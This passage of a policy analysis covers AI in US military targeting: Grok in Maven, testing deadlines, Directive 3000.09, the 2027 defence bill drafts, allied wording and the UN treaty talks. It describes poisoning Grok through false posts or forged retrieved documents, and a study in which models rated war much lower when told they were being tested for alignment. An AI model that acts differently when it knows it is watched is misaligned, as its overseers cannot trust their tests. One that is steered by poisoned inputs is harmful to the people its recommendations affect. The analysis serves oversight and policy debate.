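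Manipulation is a direct threat to targeting. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the Journal that recent tests showed it to be more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which false or biased material corrupts the data a model relies on. An enemy might also be able to distort Grok's answers without corrupting its training. The Pentagon's first agreement with xAI promised access to live posts from X, so a few false posts about a convoy could distort an answer. A forged document among the records that a Maven assistant searches could do the same.

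Some of the officials did find Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in wargames. A bad answer is also less dangerous in a training wargame than in a real operation.

The NSA's review is two years old and cannot have covered the models xAI has released since. In February, before Grok's reported use in Maven, Gregory Allen, a CSIS adviser who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal that Grok and Claude were not equal in every ability that mattered to the department. Emil Michael later praised Grok's speed, which does not show how accurate it is.

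The public replies contain little detail. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell welcomed xAI as a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil. xAI did not respond to the Journal. Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, reports that the GSA's head took his concerns to the White House. It also reports that xAI told the president's chief of staff that the government had a separate platform and that safety fixes were under way. If the platform is indeed separate, tests of the public chatbot may not apply to the version in Maven.

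In a letter dated 15 March, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth ten questions and requested answers by 30 March. She asked for a copy of the agreement with xAI, summaries of the NSA's and GSA's concerns, and an account of how the department would keep Grok from leaking secrets. She noted that hundreds of thousands of private conversations with Grok had appeared in Google search results in 2025. She also asked whether the Pentagon planned to use Grok in critical operational systems, what would prevent it from contributing to targeting errors, and whether the department had given it the usual testing and evaluation.

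In a sworn statement in June, Cameron Stanley listed targeting among the missions that Grok supports through Maven. His statement confirmed that Grok had entered an operational system but did not establish how well it performs there. The published research does not establish this either. The only wargame-style study covered here that names Grok among its models tested the commercial Grok 4.5, not the Grok Gov Model.

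### Thirty days to test a model

The Pentagon's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release applies to xAI and every other supplier. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this leaves too little time to test language models, which do many jobs and change constantly, unlike the fixed, single-purpose software the department used to test. Results for one version may not hold for the next. Kane and Chaudhry don't oppose the wider push for AI, and they consider the removal of many old barriers overdue.

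They also argue that the Pentagon's testing has not kept pace with the number of suppliers approved for its most secret networks, which has grown from one to eight. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June calls for reliable, controllable AI but names no office to ensure this and provides no money for it. It also repeats the demand to deploy new models within about a month. The department then missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They warn that poor testing could even slow adoption, because staff tend to avoid tools they have learned not to trust.

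Kane and Chaudhry cite *HalluLens* (2025), a test of how often language models make things up, as evidence that the models are unreliable. They report that frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions and, when asked about things that don't exist, invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time.

These rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. All 13 models in the test date from 2024, and several were not frontier models even then. The 85 per cent rate came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The 27 per cent rate came from Llama 3.1 405B and covers only the questions it answered, after it declined 57 per cent of them. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model in the test, declined 4 per cent and got 45 per cent of its answers wrong.

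The short questions, drawn from Wikipedia, also tested the models' memory, because the models could not look anything up. A Maven assistant can search records, so it relies less on memory. The questions about invented animals, brands and businesses are closer to a military danger. An officer might ask about an enemy unit that exists only in a false report, and a model that made up details about it would make the report more convincing.

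Even a model that made far fewer mistakes would need testing on the particular jobs staff give it.

Even a careful test can mislead if a model responds differently when the prompt reveals that it is a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the 12,800 requests began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average rating was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it, and the rating fell for every model, including Grok 4.5.

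The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the most influence on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilian casualties. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceptive, but a Pentagon test that announced its purpose could make a model look more cautious than it would be in use. Testers can easily check for this by asking the same questions with and without the announcement.

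Thirty days is probably enough for automated tests of this kind, since a computer can send thousands of questions and record the answers. It is a short time to watch staff use a model in an exercise, study their mistakes and fix the causes. Waiting also has a drawback, because the new model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces. The department could reduce this drawback by quickly adopting the new model for office work and keeping the old one for targeting until the tests are finished.

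### Work other than targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit Maven with gains in targeting and think the armed forces could make equally large gains elsewhere. In their July 2026 paper, they consider software that would forecast which artillery units are about to run short of ammunition, track stocks and transport, and draft delivery plans.

Their other example is the daily plan for air missions. Staff lock the list of targets 36 hours before the missions begin. Adding a target later means moving aircraft and crews from other jobs, which can disrupt the whole plan. Software could calculate the effects and give staff a few workable alternatives, much as parcel companies reschedule deliveries when an urgent package arrives. Matching aircraft and crews to missions currently takes 12 to 18 hours, and the authors think software could cut this to a few hours, including human review.

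Most of this doesn't require a language model. Scheduling software can follow fixed rules, such as never assigning a pilot to a weapon she isn't qualified to use, and a second program can check the result. The authors would keep language models to narrow jobs where they are less likely to make things up, such as preparing versions of documents that are safe to share with allies. A mistake could reveal a secret, but a person can compare the new version with the original before sending it.

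They acknowledge that officers who leave too much of their thinking to software may become worse at thinking critically. Commanders who see how fast the software works may cut the people and time that difficult judgements need. Software can also report high confidence in a wrong answer, and the armed forces generally lack tools that automatically flag answers likely to be wrong.

Targeting is also less separate from other military work than the title *Beyond Targeting* suggests. Planning the day's air missions includes developing and nominating targets, and the paper predicts that AI will speed up that stage too. Ammunition resupply is a better example of work in which mistakes tend to be noticed, because a unit that receives the wrong shells will report it. A staff that approves the wrong target may not find out until after the strike.

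## What the rules require of the human

For conventional weapons, no published US, British or NATO rule clearly requires someone to judge each target independently. Such a requirement would make a bad recommendation from Maven or a language model less dangerous. The existing rules make people responsible for strikes, and some require senior officials to approve a weapon before anyone uses it, but they don't specify how much a person must decide about a particular target.

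The law of war sets no minimum time or list of checks for approving an attack. Legal experts told CNN, in a report carried by ABC17 News, that the speed of AI raises new questions about when and how often a person needs to be involved.

Commanders can be stricter than the policy. Rules of engagement, which are usually secret, may require an officer's approval for every strike, and a general can add the same requirement to an order. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* cites the Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, which gives commanders final authority over targeting and acceptable risk, and concludes that people remain in the loop because targeting is a command process. That is probably how the Army means to work. But commanders can also approve several targets at once, and orders can change quickly.

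### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces the directive to November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. It chiefly requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This rule is about design, so a weapon complies if it allows its operator to use judgment, whether or not the operator does. Another paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Neither paragraph requires anyone to approve each target.

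Horowitz, whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the directive for the 2023 update, explains that the drafters left out the words "human in the loop" on purpose. On his reading, an accountable person must make an informed decision before the use of force, but that decision can come well before the weapon finds its target. He gives several examples:

- The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it, but can switch it to automatic when more missiles are coming in than anyone could track.
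- A future air-to-air missile might use computer vision to find its target after launch. A commander would authorise the use of force and an operator would launch the missile, but nobody could overrule it in flight.
- A future uncrewed aircraft might have orders to hunt enemy bombers. The commander would approve the mission, and the aircraft would then identify the bombers and fire at them.

A person makes a real decision in all three examples, but the gap between that decision and the strike varies widely. A Phalanx operator can see that missiles are approaching, while the commander who sent the uncrewed aircraft may have approved the mission hours before it met anything. Horowitz accepts that the setting matters and thinks autonomy is easier to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner". The sky is one such setting because few things there look like a bomber. He considers an autonomous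 tank much harder to build and test. A missile truck near a town poses a similar difficulty because many other vehicles use the same road.

Horowitz would also stop using "in", "on" and "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons. He argues that these terms imply constant supervision that even ordinary weapons don't have. He has a point, since nobody can call back an artillery shell. But an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, can select its target after launch, and may have to distinguish a missile launcher from a water tanker. The loop terms are still useful for saying whether a person or the weapon makes that selection, even if they are a poor basis for a legal rule.

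The Department of Defense's directive requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions. Operators must be able to understand its status and switch its functions on and off.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three before fielding. The directive exempts several categories, including purely semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles. Horowitz notes that experiments and prototypes don't need this approval.

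This review makes it harder for the armed forces to take people out of a kill chain by changing a drone's settings. Senior officials must approve any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, even if its operators normally approve every strike. They must also approve any new autonomous version of an existing weapon. A unit therefore can't lawfully install software that lets an ordinary attack drone pick its own targets unless senior officials have already approved that version. Once they have, the directive lets commanders decide when to use the autonomous mode.

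Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Horowitz considers it a strong policy. They largely agree about what it says, since Horowitz stresses that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, but they disagree about whether careful review is enough.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing," the promise covers some of the advice a president receives as well as the launch. The US government can evidently write stricter rules when it wants to, and can apply them to more than weapons.

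### Why software that only recommends falls outside

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so on the usual reading it does not cover decision-support software such as Maven.

In the missile truck example, the directive covers the missile's guidance but not the software that put the truck at the top of the list. If the truck is really a water tanker, the Pentagon will have tested the weapon thoroughly but not checked the software that caused the mistake.

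The Pentagon's AI ethics principles, adopted in 2020 and reproduced in the directive, come closer to covering Maven because they apply to AI in general. They require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to understand how the technology works. They also require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for them. That requirement suits a vehicle-recognition program better than it suits a language model, which staff can ask almost anything. None of the principles requires an officer to approve each target or look for independent evidence.

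CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat an AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, which is where much of the choosing happens.

But broadening the definition might achieve less than it seems to. If an officer approves every target, the whole kill chain could count as a semi-autonomous weapon, which the directive exempts from senior review. The software would then avoid that review because an officer clicked to approve each target, even if she had looked at the screen for only 15 seconds. Testing requirements would still apply, which would be an improvement. A broader definition would also need a standard for what a real approval involves.

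### The update that was due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 directive and required a review every year. In August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023, and no replacement appears to have become public since.

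The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update might "radically" change the American approach to AI in war. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Just Security argued in July that the definitions needed updating rather than replacing, because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

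Trump wants the directive updated to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. This instruction is so open-ended that officials could satisfy it by shortening the senior review or by extending the directive to software such as Maven. An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes so fast, but it also gives every administration a regular chance to lower the standard.

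### Assurance under the June memorandum

NSPM-11 requires the "national security enterprise" to assure that all the AI it adopts is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In engineering, assurance means showing that a system does what it should. The enterprise covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, so the duty rests with the government bodies that use AI, not with companies such as xAI. Crowell & Moring expects those bodies to pass much of the duty on to suppliers through contracts.

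The memorandum also gave the director of national intelligence, Hegseth and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to draw up a joint strategy for managing AI risks. Hegseth, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard testing methods by the same date. Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that no office has to ensure reliable AI is only partly right, because named officials must write the methods, though no single office is responsible for the results.

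This document defines "controllability" fairly weakly, as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action as needed. The definition doesn't require a person to approve a strike beforehand. A system with a person on the loop could meet it, and so perhaps could one whose operator reviews strikes afterwards and corrects the software before the next day.

The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but that passage covers free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, not who approves a target. Elsewhere, Trump criticises rival countries for using autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight, which suggests that he expects better of US forces, but he sets out no procedure to ensure it.

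The same passage on assurance is more exact about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. After the dispute with Anthropic, the White House evidently wanted to protect commanders from their suppliers, but it gave commanders much less guidance on how to guard against a supplier's mistakes.

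Two months before signing the memorandum, Trump told Time magazine that he would not let AI make lethal decisions. "It's a decision that a president has to make," he said, according to Good Morning America (2026). No president could personally approve a thousand targets in a day, so the remark is best read as a principle that a human should decide. Trump did not write that principle into NSPM-11.

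### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has meanwhile revised its joint targeting doctrine, which now gives AI a larger possible role in identifying and handling targets. Officials approved the revision in April, and Bloomberg disclosed it on 25 June in an article that also appeared as La República's *El Pentágono prevé papel más importante para la IA* (2026). Amoussou (2026) summarises the disclosure in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

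Amoussou describes the doctrine as an internal document that the Pentagon has not published, but does not call it classified. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that on 1 May the service released a new edition of its own targeting manual, which includes updates from the joint manual, among them 50 revised definitions. The newsletter doesn't specify which edition of the joint manual it means, but the Air Force could hardly have put those definitions on a public website if they were secret. "Unpublished" is therefore a safer description than "classified", though the Pentagon may restrict who can read the document.

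Under existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The new doctrine's passage about AI describes possible future systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's current AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. That assurance is compatible with the doctrine because it concerns only current tools.

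The change could still matter. Like the AI agents in Hegseth's January strategy, a system of this kind might start preparing a strike before any analyst had accepted the first detection. An analyst's inattention, which now delays a strike, could then let the preparations continue.

This would not necessarily put people on the loop for the strike itself. Amoussou's summary refers to "certain steps" without listing them. A commander could let software start a search but insist on approving any attack, since the risks are very different. By the time the commander was asked to approve, though, the system would already have investigated the target and matched it with a weapon, which may make refusing harder.

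A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from various operations, so it is unlikely to be simply a product of Hegseth's January strategy or the war with Iran. The Air Force's new manual also adds requirements to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The two changes don't conflict, but software that starts more steps by itself would give staff more proposals to check for civilian harm.

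### Two drafts of the 2027 defence bill

The directive has no rules for software that recommends targets, but Congress could write them. The defence bill is the most likely place for them, because Congress passes one every year and uses it to instruct the Pentagon on policy.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for 2027 on 5 June. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the key provision, which would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. These include systems for planning operations, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. Maven clearly fits, and so does a language model that suggests courses of action in it.

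Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". In traditional planning, he said, many people with different expertise check one another's work. AI may take the same factors into account, but nobody can easily see how it reached its answer. Planning software may also remove colleagues who could have objected, so there is good reason to regulate it even if it makes fewer mistakes than people.

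The House wording is broad enough that it could cover an AI weather forecast, which can materially influence a decision about an air strike. Few people would want a forecast to go through the same process as a program that names targets. William Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supported oversight by Congress but worried that restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the technology improved. Stricter rules for software that nominates or ranks particular targets, and lighter rules for everything else, would address much of this concern.

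The provision also calls for guidelines but doesn't specify what they must contain. The Pentagon could comply by requiring independent evidence for each target, or by repeating that staff should use appropriate judgment. The separate House bill is narrower but would set a specific requirement that AI-generated targets be checked against a non-AI source.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the draft's language to a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) covers the review of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons.

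The committee's draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives it more content. The systems it covers would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, intervene and stop them
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
- give the people in charge enough information to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

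The records could be especially valuable. A log of why Maven recommended the school in Minab would help investigators work out whether AI contributed to the strike. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. Neither measure would stop a strike in progress, and the Pentagon might keep the records secret, but investigators could rely less on anonymous recollections.

The requirement that a human be able to intervene is harder to apply. Horowitz's future missile would comply with the present directive even though nobody could overrule it after launch. A strict reading of the Senate draft might forbid such a missile, or require it to abort the attack on its own in certain conditions. The interpretation would matter most where jamming is heavy, because armed forces there have the greatest need for weapons that work without a radio link.

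The Senate draft would write the existing senior review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it alone. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. For conventional weapons, it would require that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". This would not require them to approve each strike, because a commander can be responsible for a mission without seeing every target.

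The draft tells the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its supporters are not trying to slow the Pentagon down. It would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget the administration had cut by two-thirds. A demanding test standard won't achieve much if the office has too few people to run the tests.

| | House draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|
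| Committee approval | 5 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 |
| Software that recommends targets | Pentagon must write or revise guidelines | Rules on military AI, with required records of target selection |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Left largely to the Pentagon | Written into law |
| Human approval of every conventional strike | Not required | Not required |

The Senate and House versions were both only committee drafts in June, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion, so a compromise could easily leave out the most specific requirements.

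The Pentagon has been organising for autonomous warfare faster than it has been writing the rules. The Senate draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, responsible for training, doctrine and preparing forces for other commands to use. Hegseth proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners received deadlines two months later. The new command may start training people to use autonomous weapons before the updated directive is public.

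### British and NATO wording

Britain and NATO use similar language. The table draws on The Cove, which lists several of these phrases together, and on the Financial Times report quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval*.

| Policy | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
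| British policy, 2022 | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Selecting and attacking targets |
| British military publication JSP 936, 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" | AI in defence |
| NATO principles, 2021, revised 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" | AI in defence |

Every version of the rules contains the word "appropriate". Governments have good reason to use it, because the same policy has to cover a ship under attack from twenty missiles and a planned strike on a house. A fixed rule strict enough for the strike could keep the ship's crew from responding in time. But an officer who approves targets too quickly can almost always argue that the speed was appropriate. A list of factors to consider, such as the number of civilians nearby and the time available, would keep the policy flexible and make that argument easier to test.

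The British policy of 2022 is broader than the American directive in that it calls for human involvement in selecting targets as well as attacking them. Much of that selection now happens in decision-support software. Britain's wider policy also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", as do campaigners against autonomous weapons. According to Horowitz, the US government has consistently opposed the phrase because many existing guided weapons don't receive the level of supervision it implies.

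Britain's 2022 policy never promised a human in the loop. Depending on the context, Britain could let an air-defence system fire by itself while a person supervised it. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, made the policy sound stricter than it is when he told the Financial Times, in a report published by early June, "I always say there must be a human in the loop." But he added that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one.

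The proposal to make human involvement optional could let officials decide that a situation requires none, whereas the present wording lets them argue only about how much it requires. Carns described exceptional circumstances, so he may have had only air defence or heavy jamming in mind. A published list of exceptions would show whether he was describing the existing policy or asking for a new one.

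NATO's principles apply to AI generally, so they can cover a program that recommends targets, but they are also the least specific. "Clear human responsibility" requires an alliance to know who will answer for a strike, but doesn't specify what that person must check. This omission matters when allies share targets. In The Cove's 90-second scenario, the American supplier of the recommendation and the Australian commander could each follow their own country's policy while assuming the other had done the careful review.

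### The UN talks and the limits of a weapons treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting the elements of a possible agreement, and its deadline is the convention's review conference in November 2026. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, their area and how long they operate.

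In a joint statement to the group in September 2025, 42 states said they wanted to begin negotiations based on the draft, according to The Cove. Support for negotiations has since grown to more than 70 states. The United States and Russia have long resisted a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

The November conference could not have changed the law for any armed force by December, whatever it decided. A new protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after 20 states accept it, and then binds only the states that accept it. Supporters who tire of the consensus rule could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster bombs. That would be quicker, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out at first.

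Even a widely accepted treaty might not cover decision-support systems. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The experts' draft centres on weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention. The drone in Zaporizhzhia would fit that description if the Ukrainian account is right, but Maven would not, as long as someone approves each strike.

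Negotiators could widen the definition to include targeting software, as CSIS proposes for US policy. But a treaty covering most military software might attract even fewer signatures. Alternatively, they could keep the weapons treaty narrow and deal with decision support separately. The UN has already held talks on military AI in general, and Human Rights Watch raised the use of AI in choosing targets in its June briefing for those talks. However, they are much further from producing a binding text than the weapons talks.

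A weapons treaty would indirectly affect how commanders use some of the software's recommendations. If Maven recommended sending an autonomous drone to hunt for launchers, the treaty could limit where the drone went and require the commander to understand what it might attack. The commander would then have to question the recommendation more closely. The treaty would do nothing similar when the software recommends a fixed building and a person approves a strike with an ordinary missile. The two Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab were ordinary missiles, sent to a place that someone had chosen before launch.
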